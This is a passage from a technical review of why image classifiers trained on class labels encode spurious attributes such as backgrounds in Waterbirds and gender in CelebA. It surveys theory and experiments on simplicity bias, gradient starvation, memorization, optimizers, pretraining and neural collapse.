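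Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a version that makes clearer what happens when there are too few classes. They no longer require the hidden variables to lie on a sphere, and instead assume that the true class probabilities have the form softmax(W\*z) for some matrix W\* with one row per class. As before, the image must preserve all the information in z, and training must reach the global minimum. Only differences between rows affect the probabilities, so one can subtract the average row from each. The rank of the resulting matrix, n′, is the number of independent combinations of the hidden variables that the labels depend on. If the network has at least n′ features, every optimal solution satisfies

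h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\*,

where U contains the final layer's weights and A has rank n′. The final layer multiplies ν(z) by zero, so ν(z) has no effect on the loss. It can be any continuous function of the hidden variables, however nonlinear, or absent altogether.

One of their simulations shows how much a linear probe can miss when n′ is small. The 64 class labels depended on only eight combinations of 16 hidden variables, and the network had eight features, so none were left to encode ν(z). Ordinary linear regression on the features recovered about half of the variance in the hidden variables, in line with n′/n = 8/16. A method that exploits sparsity recovered nearly all of it, because at most three variables were nonzero in any example.

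### Applying the theorems to two classes

Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes each, so W\* has two rows. After subtracting the average row, one row is the negative of the other, so n′ is at most 1. The theorem then requires the features to encode only a single number, the log-odds of one class over the other, and leaves a ResNet-50's other 2,047 dimensions unconstrained. Sparse recovery doesn't help, since it needs n′ to be at least twice the number of variables that are nonzero at once, which is 2 even if only one variable is nonzero at a time.

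Suppose the bird is sometimes hard to make out, and that within each class its appearance is unrelated to the background. If background and class agree in 95% of images, a water background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a land background divides them by 19. If the odds based on the bird alone are 9 to 1, a land background changes them to 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%, so the best possible classifier for this data would predict "landbird". Its single number would have to encode the background, but only combined with the evidence from the bird, as in the table of scores above.

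Now suppose the bird is always clear enough to determine the label. The background then adds nothing, because

P(class | bird, background) = P(class | bird).

The ideal classifier gives the background no weight, however strongly it correlates with the label. Waterbirds is close to this case, since the species determines the label and most photographs presumably show enough of the bird to identify its species. CelebA may be further from it. Some hair is between blond and brown, and gender could help predict the label in those images.

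The theorem doesn't strictly apply when the label is certain, because a softmax with finite weights never gives any class a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If a classifier already gets every image right, doubling its scores lowers the cross-entropy further, so the loss has no global minimum. Training can only approach the lowest possible loss, and how it does so can affect which features the model uses. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies a linear task in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Standard training still produced a model that depended on the shortcut, which the paper attributes to gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with large margins.

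### Attributes that the labels don't require

Networks also encode attributes that are useless for their task. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks on several sets of images, mostly computer-generated, to recognize only the category of the object. They then fitted linear probes for other properties and measured the correlation between the predicted and true values:

| Image set and property | From raw pixels | From a trained ResNet-18 |
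|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |

Reizinger and colleagues' theorem can't explain all of these results, though they present them as support for it. In Shapes 3D, each of the four object shapes appears in every size, so size doesn't help to predict shape. In Zhou and Klindt's terms, an ideal classifier's Az would contain no information about size, and all of that information would be in ν(z), which the loss doesn't constrain.

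Size was much easier to read from the network than from raw pixels, but this test had no untrained network for comparison. Reizinger and colleagues included one in a separate test on ordinary photographs, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Human annotators had marked how each photograph differed from the typical one, for instance in pose or brightness. With balanced data, linear probes detected most of these factors significantly better than chance, though some, such as unusual darkness or brightness, could also be read from untrained networks or raw pixels. With 1,000 classes, the labels could in principle force a network to encode up to 999 directions.

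To fit its labels, a bird classifier needs at most one direction in its representation. If the background can be read from other directions, either training added it even though the labels didn't require it, or it was already readable before training and training didn't remove it.

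## Why does training on class labels build the attribute in and keep it?

When the bird is clear in every photograph, the ideal classifier doesn't need the background. But training changes the weights in small steps that each lower the loss, and early on, using the background is often the quickest way to lower it. Researchers have worked out most of the details in very small networks with artificial data, where they can set exactly how hard each feature is to learn.

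### A head start for the simpler feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built their data from strings of bits, each +1 or −1. The class label is the parity, or product, of c of these bits. The attribute is the parity of a separate, smaller set of s bits, and it matches the label in a fraction p of the examples. The remaining bits are noise. Parity rapidly becomes harder to learn as the number of bits grows, because knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict it. For the same reason, a linear probe on the raw bits can't predict the attribute better than chance. If a linear probe can predict it from the network's hidden layer, that layer must have computed it.

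The first gradient shows how strongly training will change each weight. Qiu and colleagues calculated how far the gradient on the relevant bits exceeds the gradient on the noise bits, for a suitable neuron:

- attribute bits: (p − ½)(ξₛ₋₁ − ξₛ₊₁)
- core bits: ½(ξ_c₋₁ − ξ_c₊₁)

Here ξₖ is a Fourier coefficient of the majority function. The majority function appears because a neuron with equal weights fires when most of its inputs are positive. These coefficients shrink rapidly as k grows, so a feature that depends on fewer bits gets a larger gradient. For 21 bits in total, a 4-bit attribute, a 10-bit core feature and p = 0.9, the attribute's gradient is about 16 times the core feature's.

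The attribute's advantage also depends on how well it predicts the label. Dividing the first formula by the second leaves a factor of 2p − 1, which is the correlation between attribute and label. This factor is 0.9 at p = 0.95 and zero when the groups are balanced.

The same factor appears in two other analyses. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, studied a two-layer convolutional network. In their artificial images, one patch contains the core feature with strength β_c and another contains the attribute with strength βₛ. They prove that the network learns the attribute first if

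β_c³ < βₛ³(2p − 1).

When the attribute agrees with the label in 95% of training examples (p = 0.95), it needs to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature to be learned first, compared with 71% at p = 0.6. The network's weight on each feature grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current size, so a small lead quickly becomes large. By the time the network has learned the attribute, its weights for the core feature have barely moved from their random starting values, and it gets the minority examples wrong.

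Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed a linearized network, an approximation that holds when the weights stay close to their starting values. Their condition is βₛ(2p − 1) > β_c, without the cubes. The *margin* is the score for the correct class minus the score for the other, so a negative margin means an error. When the condition holds, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example during an initial period of training. Neither proof covers training to its end.

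Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on Waterbirds. Every few epochs they gave it training images of landbirds on land, then only the birds from those images, then only the backgrounds. The scores for the backgrounds alone levelled off much sooner than those for the birds alone. They observed a realistic network directly, but tested only one of the four groups, and cut-out birds and empty scenes are unlike the photographs the network trained on.

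The tendency to learn simple features before complex ones is called *simplicity bias*. The background in Waterbirds is probably a simpler feature than the bird, since colour and texture over most of the image identify it. But nobody has a measure of simplicity that would settle this for photographs the way the number of bits does for parity.

### Where a network that uses only the attribute settles

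Suppose the network has learned the attribute and nothing else. Every majority example then has some margin m, and every minority example has margin −m. The average loss is

−p log φ(m) − (1 − p) log φ(−m), where φ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

φ(m) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of a majority example. The loss is lowest when this probability equals p, which means

m = log(p/(1 − p)).

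At p = 0.95, m is log 19, or 2.94. A water background multiplied the odds of "waterbird" by the same factor of 19 for the best possible classifier.

At this point the attribute stops growing, but the core feature still has a gradient. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. That probability is 1 − p for majority examples, which make up a fraction p of the data, and p for minority examples, which make up the remaining 1 − p. Each group therefore contributes a total of p(1 − p). These contributions cancel for the attribute because they have opposite signs, but they have the same sign for the core feature and add up to 2p(1 − p).

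Without any correlation, a network that had learned nothing would give each class a probability of ½, and the total pull towards the core feature would be ½. Learning the attribute first therefore multiplies the core feature's gradient by

2p(1 − p) / ½ = 4p(1 − p).

This is 0.19 at p = 0.95 and 0.04 at p = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues prove the result assuming that one part of the network has reached the best attribute-only solution while the rest still outputs roughly zero. More generally, an easy feature can lower the loss so much that little gradient remains for the others, which is known as *gradient starvation*.

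The 5% of examples that break the correlation supply half of the remaining gradient for the core feature, so whether the model keeps that feature depends heavily on them.

### The core feature arrives late

Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using new examples at every step. The network eventually fit the core feature perfectly, even at p = 0.99. The time this took hardly changed until p reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. The formula suggests a similar pattern, since 4p(1 − p) is still 0.64 at p = 0.8 but falls to 0.36 at 0.9. An attribute nearly as complex as the core feature also caused some delay.

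With a 4-bit attribute, a 10-bit core feature and p = 0.9, learning had two clear stages. The network first predicted the attribute almost perfectly, and only later began to use the core feature. But this sharp division depends on parity. Qiu and colleagues also tried *staircase* functions, which take the sign of a sum such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

In a staircase function, the first bit partly predicts the output, and each further bit improves the prediction. With a 7-bit staircase as the attribute and a 14-bit one as the core feature, the network learned both at the same time, though at first it had learned more of the attribute. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data because their loss curves look more like those of real tasks. If so, methods that find minority examples by looking for mistakes early in training may work less well on real data than on the usual benchmarks.

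### Why the attribute stays

One might expect the network to drop the attribute once it has learned a feature that is always right. To see why it doesn't, let the core feature contribute γ_c to the margin of every example, and let the attribute add γₛ for majority examples and subtract γₛ for minority ones. Qiu and colleagues write the loss as

−p log φ(γ_c + γₛ) − (1 − p) log φ(γ_c − γₛ).

For any finite γ_c, the best γₛ is positive as long as p is above one half. At p = 0.95, increasing γₛ makes the network more confident about 95% of the examples and less confident about the other 5%, which lowers the average loss until the minority margins get too small. The table shows the best γₛ at this p for several values of γ_c. Its last column gives the core feature's gradient as a fraction of its value without the correlation.

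| Core margin | Best attribute margin | Majority margin | Minority margin | Relative core gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 2.94 | −2.94 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 3.17 | −1.17 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 5.51 | 2.49 | 0.43 |

With a core margin of 2, the network classifies every example correctly, but the attribute still contributes nearly as much to the score as the core feature. A minority example has a margin of only 0.25, compared with 3.75 for a majority example, so a small disturbance, such as a partly hidden bird, could push its margin below zero.

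Qiu and colleagues state that the best attribute margin goes to zero as the core margin goes to infinity. Their formula gives a different limit. When both sums are large, the loss is close to

p e^−(γ_c + γₛ) + (1 − p) e^−(γ_c − γₛ),

which is lowest at γₛ = ½ log(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47 at p = 0.95. The attribute's share of the total score does shrink to zero, but its absolute contribution only halves. This makes their case for persistence stronger than they claim.

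On balanced data p is one half, and the best attribute margin is zero whatever the core margin. This helps explain why refitting the last layer on balanced data can reduce a network's reliance on the attribute. Training on balanced data wouldn't necessarily remove the attribute from the hidden layer, because the last layer can bring the attribute's contribution to zero by giving the relevant neurons zero weight. The gradient on a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, so training would then barely change what that neuron computes.

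Qiu and colleagues fitted linear probes on balanced data to check what the hidden layer retained. At high p, the attribute remained easy to decode long after the network had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on large weights. At p of about 0.6, the attribute became harder to decode as the core feature came to dominate.

The two-margin loss explains only part of this difference. At p = 0.6 the best attribute margin starts at 0.41 and falls towards 0.20, so the attribute never affects the predictions much. But the margin also falls by half at p = 0.9, from 2.20 towards 1.10, so the loss doesn't explain why the hidden layer loses the attribute at p = 0.6 and keeps it at p = 0.9.

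### Separate neurons for each feature

Qiu and colleagues found that the hidden neurons had split into two groups. Some had large weights on the attribute bits, and almost all of these kept them throughout training. Others, the core neurons, started with small weights on the attribute bits and gradually developed large weights on the core bits. Qiu and colleagues saw the same split with parities and staircases, and also in a four-layer network, where core neurons in one layer took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

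For parity, Qiu and colleagues can partly explain why attribute neurons don't switch to the core feature. If a neuron's weights on the core bits are too small to affect whether it fires, the contributions of different examples to the gradient on those bits cancel out, so the gradient doesn't move the neuron towards the core feature. The proof assumes that the network already splits into two parts and that the core part responds equally strongly to every example. They don't prove that such a split must form or last.

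Their evidence for a similar split in image networks is weaker. They refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 to predict either the class or the attribute, and for each counted the features weighted above some threshold. We added the last column, which shows how many features the two sets would share if each were chosen at random from the network's 2,048 features.

| Dataset | Core features | Attribute features | In both | Expected by chance |
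|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |

The domino images put a simple picture, such as a handwritten digit, next to a harder one, such as a truck or a car. The counts show that the last layer can predict the bird and the background from mostly different features, which matters for retraining that layer. Qiu and colleagues take the small overlap between these features as a sign of two separate subnetworks, but the overlap is slightly larger than chance would produce, so it isn't evidence that training actively keeps the features apart.

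### A proof that follows training from the start

Each of Qiu and colleagues' proofs covers one stage of training and assumes that the previous stage went as expected. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a two-layer network from its random initial weights to its final accuracy, training both layers together by ordinary SGD.

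The inputs are strings of d bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ (exclusive or, XOR). The attribute is the third bit, which agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples. XOR is harder because neither of the first two bits predicts the label by itself. Since the attribute is one of the inputs, this model is more about how much weight the network gives it than whether the network can compute it.

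Training goes through three phases. Their lengths are given without constant factors, where η is the learning rate and θ is the size of the initial weights.

| Phase | Length in steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Each neuron's weight on the attribute comes to have the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | The attribute weights grow exponentially, until the network's predictions follow the attribute |
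| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The attribute weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all |

Because the signs match in phase Ia, every active neuron pushes the prediction towards the attribute. In phase Ib, the XOR weights can also grow exponentially, at a similar rate. They fall behind because each step also adds a fixed amount to the attribute weights, and the corresponding amount for XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d. Nothing suppresses the XOR weights yet, so the attribute's lead in this phase comes entirely from its head start.

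In Phase II, the margins of majority examples are large, so those examples produce very little gradient, and XOR loses most of the gradient it needs to grow. If the minority examples are rare enough, they can't make up for the loss. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then tends to 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups as d grows. This happens even though the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the attribute weren't there.

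"Rare enough" here means that the minority share, 1 − p, shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of bits, d, increases. The theorem therefore does not apply to a fixed p such as 0.95, although the analysis of phases Ia and Ib does. The theorem also describes the network at a particular stopping time, and doesn't rule out that the network would eventually learn XOR with longer training.

For phase II with a fixed p, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely mainly on simulations with 100 bits and ten neurons. When the minority share was large enough, the attribute weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. Neurons with large XOR weights had small attribute weights, and vice versa, so these networks also split into two groups. More neurons learned XOR when the minority share was larger. Some neurons still encoded the attribute at the end of training, even with the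 weakest correlations tested.

Their equations suggest why the attribute weights turn around. In phase II, the change in an attribute weight w at each step is roughly proportional to

η w (p − φ(γ)),

where γ is the average size of the margins. The weight grows while φ(γ) is below p and shrinks once φ(γ) exceeds it. The balance point is γ = log(p/(1 − p)), exactly where Qiu and colleagues' attribute-only network settles.

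LaBonte and Muthukumar also prove a result for a single idealized neuron that has reached this balance. Its XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)),

and eventually overtakes the attribute weight. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, this takes about 18 units of time at p = 0.95, 59 at p = 0.99 and 404 at p = 0.999, where a unit is 1/η steps. So the core feature is delayed but not lost, and the delay becomes severe only when the correlation is very strong.

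The idealization is less believable for weak correlations. It gives 21 units at p = 0.6 but only 11 at p = 0.8, which implies that a weaker correlation can make XOR harder to learn. This happens because the lemma ties the neuron's output weight to its attribute weight, and a neuron with a small output weight learns slowly, whereas a real network can use other neurons.

### When the network memorizes the exceptions

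In the simulations so far, the network could reduce its errors on minority examples only by learning the core feature, because it rarely or never saw the same example twice. Real training sets are finite, so a large network can memorize the minority examples instead, after which they no longer produce a gradient.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated this effect in a simple linear classifier. Each input has a core feature, an attribute whose scale makes it faster to learn, and a set of random numbers unique to that example. In their illustration, p is 0.9. Without the random numbers, the classifier first used the attribute, then shifted to the core feature as it learned to fit the minority examples, and did well on new data. With the random numbers, it used them to fit the minority examples one by one and never shifted to the core feature.

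In the limit of many examples and weak regularization, both classifiers provably reach perfect training accuracy, but on new examples the first predicts the class and the second predicts the attribute. The proof requires enough random numbers per example that different examples hardly overlap, and it covers only linear models.

Memorization also removes the main limit on the attribute's contribution. In the two-margin calculation, that contribution stops growing when minority examples push it down as strongly as majority examples push it up. If the network fits the minority examples by memorizing them, they stop pushing it down, and it can keep growing.

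Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network had perfect training accuracy but only 60% accuracy on the worst test group. It was probably somewhere between recognizing birds equally well on any background, which should have produced a higher test accuracy, and only memorizing the exceptions, which should have produced a much lower one. Qiu and colleagues saw something similar in their parity task, where many networks trained on a fixed set of examples never learned the core feature well.

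### Learning rate and optimizer

How much a network relies on the attribute also depends on training choices unrelated to the data, such as the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on spurious attributes. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize coloured digits on data with p = 0.975. On test images where colour didn't predict the digit, its accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% depending on the learning rate, and higher rates generally gave better accuracy.

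In their explanation, large steps make the network's scores grow quickly. In the attribute-only network at p = 0.95, with margins of 2.94 and −2.94, minority examples account for about 75% of the loss. If a large step doubles all the scores, they account for 99%, because the loss keeps growing on confident errors and nearly vanishes on confident correct answers. The gradient from the minority examples is then 19 times as large as the gradient from the majority examples, and it acts entirely against the attribute. The next update can therefore undo much of what the attribute neurons had learned.

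Barsbey and colleagues looked for this in individual neurons, which they classified by whether they responded more selectively to the digit or to the colour. With a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all neurons that favoured the digit after the first ten or so steps still did so at the end of training, while neurons that favoured the colour were much less stable. In one example, a neuron's dependence on colour grew, then dropped abruptly after a large update. They also found that networks whose loss had at some point come mostly from minority examples did better on the balanced test. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation across training runs, and other effects of the learning rate could contribute.

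These results conflict with Qiu and colleagues' experiments on bit strings, which used a learning rate of 0.0001 and found stable attribute neurons. Both findings could be right for their own settings. The benefit of larger learning rates also varies a lot. For a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates.

The choice of optimizer can reduce the attribute's head start more directly. With plain gradient descent, a feature with a 16 times larger gradient gets a 16 times larger update. Adam, the most widely used alternative, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which removes much of this advantage. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer network on a task with one simple feature and one that requires a nonlinear boundary. It proves that gradient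 descent ends up using only the simple feature, while a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient ends up using both. The proof fixes the output layer and replaces the usual loss with a linear one. In experiments with ordinary training, Adam learned the core feature better than SGD on Qiu and colleagues' bit strings and gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

All of these theorems concern networks with one or two layers and no pretraining, whereas Waterbirds classifiers usually start from pretrained weights. Qiu and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with random initial weights fails to learn the core feature on Waterbirds. On both Waterbirds and the domino images, their pretrained networks relied much less on the attribute throughout training than randomly initialized ones did, and a stronger correlation affected them less.

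## How much of the attribute was readable before training on the task?

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) probed networks before and after training on two sets of artificial images to find out how much training on class labels adds to what is already readable.

Each image in the Trifeature set shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Each image in the Navon set shows a large letter made up of many small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify images by one property while the others varied independently. They then fitted linear probes for every property, again using images in which the properties were uncorrelated. Guessing would give 14.3% accuracy on Trifeature and 4.3% on Navon.

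Colour was perfectly readable from an untrained ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Shape was harder to read and texture hardest, but both were well above chance. On the Navon images, probes on that AlexNet layer identified the large letter and the small letter with over 60% accuracy each, compared with about 25% for probes on ResNet-50.

Training made the target property more readable unless it was already perfectly readable. Hermann and Lampinen call this enhancement. The other properties became less readable than in the untrained network (suppression), but stayed above chance. A network trained on shape therefore encodes colour at least partly because the untrained network already did, and training removed only some of that information. Hermann and Lampinen also compared networks by which images they represent as similar. By that measure, a network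 trained on one property resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on another property.

An object's size may also have been easy to read from Reizinger and colleagues' network before they trained it to recognize shapes.

### When the attribute predicts the class

Unlike these suppressed properties, spurious attributes help to predict the label. Hermann and Lampinen tested this case by training networks on Trifeature images in which two properties always agreed (p = 1), so either one was enough to predict the label. After training, one property was always much more readable than the other, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks. In some layers, training made the less readable property even harder to read, although it predicted the label perfectly.

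In another experiment, one property determined the label and a second agreed with it in a fraction p of the images. Each property had ten possible values, so p = 0.1 means no correlation. After training, the second property was generally as readable as in the untrained AlexNet or less so. The strength of the correlation made little difference until p reached 0.9, when the property became slightly more readable than before training. Zhang and colleagues saw a clearer rise in colour information with p in their coloured digits, so the pattern probably depends on the data.

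Two pairs of visual properties are weak evidence that initial readability decides which property a network relies on. Hermann and Lampinen got a similar result with a small fully connected network trained on strings of bits. A weighted sum of the bits could detect the easy feature, whereas the hard one required an exclusive or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy feature matched only 80% of the time. In one set of runs, a probe on the untrained network could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard one no better than chance.

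The hard feature became reliably readable only in networks that used it, and a nonlinear probe read it little better than a linear one. The easy feature was fairly readable even when it was useless for the task. When the easy feature agreed with the label 65% of the time, it became more readable early in training, then less readable as the network learned the hard feature. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar decline at p of about 0.6.

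### Why random layers keep simple attributes readable

Suppose a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x, already tells land from water. A layer with random weights multiplies the image by a random matrix R. If R has N rows, and its entries are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/N, then

(Rw) · (Rx) ≈ w · x,

with a typical error of roughly ‖w‖‖x‖/√N. A probe with weights Rw therefore gives nearly the same scores after the random layer as w gave before it. The error is about 2% of ‖w‖‖x‖ when N is 2,048, but 19% when N is 29. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a related guarantee for distances: a random linear map into enough dimensions very probably changes the distance between two points only slightly.

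Layer width may explain part of what Hermann and Lampinen saw in AlexNet. They narrowed its fully connected layers to 29 units for the Trifeature images, and every property became harder to read in those layers, even without training.

Real networks also apply a nonlinear function after each multiplication, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, studied how this changes the cosine of the angle between two inputs. They quote a formula for wide, fully connected random layers, under which two perpendicular inputs (cosine 0) have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, so different images become more alike. But a random convolutional layer nearly preserved the cosines between natural photographs. Nachum and colleagues attribute this to large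 patches of almost uniform colour, and prove it for simplified black-and-white images.

Random layers can also make properties readable that weren't readable from the raw input. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use classical theory to show that a linear probe can recover any sufficiently smooth property of the input from enough random nonlinear features. In their simulation, two hidden variables generated each input. Once a random network had about 100 features, a probe recovered both variables almost perfectly.

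Training still made the two variables account for much more of the variance in the network's features. They explained about 20% in a wide random network, 78% in a network trained to output them, and 99% when training also strongly penalized large weights. These networks were trained on the variables themselves rather than on class labels, but the result shows that training can make a property much more prominent in a representation even when a probe could already read it perfectly.

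This also happens outside images. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained molecule model and 0.581 on the same architecture with random weights.

The background in a photograph is a good candidate for such an easily preserved attribute because it usually covers much of the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of area with images of a circle and a square, whose colours both helped to predict the class. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on its colour more than the best possible classifier would. If the difference in size was large enough, this happened even when the circle's colour was the less reliable clue.

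### What pretraining had already put there

Most Waterbirds and CelebA classifiers start from weights pretrained on ImageNet or a larger collection of images. Izmailov and colleagues fitted probes for the spurious attribute to many pretrained networks, before and after training them on the new task. They balanced the groups in the data used to fit the probes and scored each probe on its worst group.

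Training on Waterbirds did not make the background consistently more or less readable. A probe read the background from one trained ResNet-50 with 91.4% worst-group accuracy, and most of that readability probably came from ImageNet pretraining. The bird was also largely readable before training on Waterbirds, since refitting only the last layer of the ImageNet network gave 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues also found no consistent trend for satellite images, where the class was land use and the attribute was the region of the world.

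On CelebA, gender became less readable in many of the networks during training. In the small-network theories, training makes a network encode a correlated attribute, but those theories start from a network that hasn't learned the attribute. A pretrained network may already encode gender in many more ways than a hair-color classifier needs, and training can weaken some of them while the last layer still relies on others.

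The starting network also strongly affected how readable the core feature became. A randomly initialized ResNet-50 did poorly on Waterbirds and the satellite images even after training. On CelebA, it came closer to the pretrained networks, perhaps because that dataset has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

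Some classifiers leave the pretrained network frozen and train only a linear layer on top. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) describes using CLIP this way and notes that its features, learned from images paired with text, already encode many spurious correlations. Any attribute in such a classifier's representation was there before training on the class labels, which only determine how much weight the final layer gives it.

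Pretraining does not make every attribute linearly readable. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that linear probes failed to identify patients' race from some models' features, while a small neural network succeeded.

### Pretraining can change which shortcut wins

The starting weights also affect which features a classifier uses. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in data where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. Its predictions on balanced test images mostly followed colour when training started from random weights, but mostly followed the animal when it started from ImageNet weights. ImageNet includes dogs and cats, so pretraining had already taught the network features that distinguish them.

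Lim and colleagues also measured how closely the animal labels and the colour labels matched the directions in which the network learns fastest. The animal labels matched better throughout training in the pretrained network, while the colour labels matched better both early and late in training in the randomly initialized one. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks favour whichever feature is easier at the start.

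Pretraining can introduce shortcuts as well as remove them. *ModelDiff* (2022) compares two ways of training a network by examining which training images influence its predictions. Applied to ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds, with and without ImageNet pretraining, the method suggested two differences, which the researchers then tested by editing images:

| Edit to the image | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
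|---|---|---|
| Add a small yellow square | "Landbird" probability rises by 12% | "Landbird" probability falls |
| Add a human face to the background | No significant change | "Landbird" probability rises by up to 4% |

The network trained from scratch had apparently learned that yellow birds are landbirds. The pretrained one had not, but it responded to faces, which appear in the background of some landbird images. The comparison is also between a poor bird classifier (63.9% average accuracy from scratch) and a fairly good one (89.1% pretrained). The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that some studies find that pretraining makes models more robust, while others suggest that the benefit may disappear after fine-tuning.

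### Which feature does a language model follow?

A 2026 experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, tested how far the pretrained representation determines which of two features a classifier learns. The researchers defined 37 features of text, such as its language, its tone and whether it contains code. For each pair, they trained classifiers on passages in which the two features always went together, for example Spanish code versus English prose. They then tested the classifiers on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that labels Spanish prose as "code" has learned to detect Spanish rather than code.

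One kind of classifier was trained by fine-tuning all the model's weights, and the other by fitting a linear probe to the original model's activations, averaged over the passage. For each method, every feature has a single *strength*, chosen so that the difference between two features' strengths predicts how firmly a classifier follows one over the other. On pairs of features not used to calculate the strengths, probes followed the stronger feature 96.5% of the time and fine-tuned classifiers 92.4%.

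For the probe, strength was mostly a matter of how far a feature shifts the average activations. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one feature moves a passage's activations by +a or −a from some midpoint, and the other moves them by +b or −b. The two training classes then have their centres at a + b and −a − b, so a simple probe points along a + b. A test passage that combines +a with −b gets the score

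(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

Both features fit the training data perfectly, so the class labels give no basis for choosing between them. The classifier therefore relies on the feature with the larger shift in the pretrained representation.

Fine-tuning and the probe ranked the features somewhat differently, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Fine-tuning's ranking was closer to the size of each feature's shift at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer (0.85). Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, but barely affected the probe. So the original activations predict much, but not all, of what fine-tuning learns.

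AI agents did most of the work in this experiment, and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. The experiment is also an extreme case because the correlation was perfect. When the researchers added passages that broke the correlation and labeled them by the weaker feature, the effect depended on the number of these passages rather than their share of the data.

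### How much is left for the class labels to explain?

A Waterbirds classifier pretrained on ImageNet was "trained only on class labels" only if those include ImageNet's labels. The bird labels explain little of why the background is readable, but more of how much weight the final layer gives it. In many CelebA classifiers, training on hair color made gender less readable, so for those classifiers we need to explain why gender stayed as readable as it did.

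In coloured digits, colour is easy to read from the pixels, so even a network trained from scratch doesn't have to learn to extract it. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training can make colour more prominent. Qiu and colleagues' parity task is the clearest case of training on class labels building an attribute into a network, because no linear probe could read the attribute from the raw bits.

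## Why do examples with the same attribute form clusters inside a class?

When a network keeps training after it has fitted every label, its representations of the training images in each class tend to shrink towards a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and named it *neural collapse*. If the collapse were complete, every waterbird in the training set would have the same 2,048 feature values whatever its background, and no one could recover the background from them with a probe or k-means. *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (2024) derives the same result for groups of patients, which would not vary around the class average at full collapse. However, Le and colleagues found clusters of men and women within a hair-color class.

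### Why a class would shrink to a point

Most theories of neural collapse treat each training image's representation h as a set of numbers that training can choose freely. For a given final layer, with weights W and constants b, each image of class k then poses the same problem, which is to find the h that minimizes

ℓ(Wh + b, k) + (λ/2)‖h‖².

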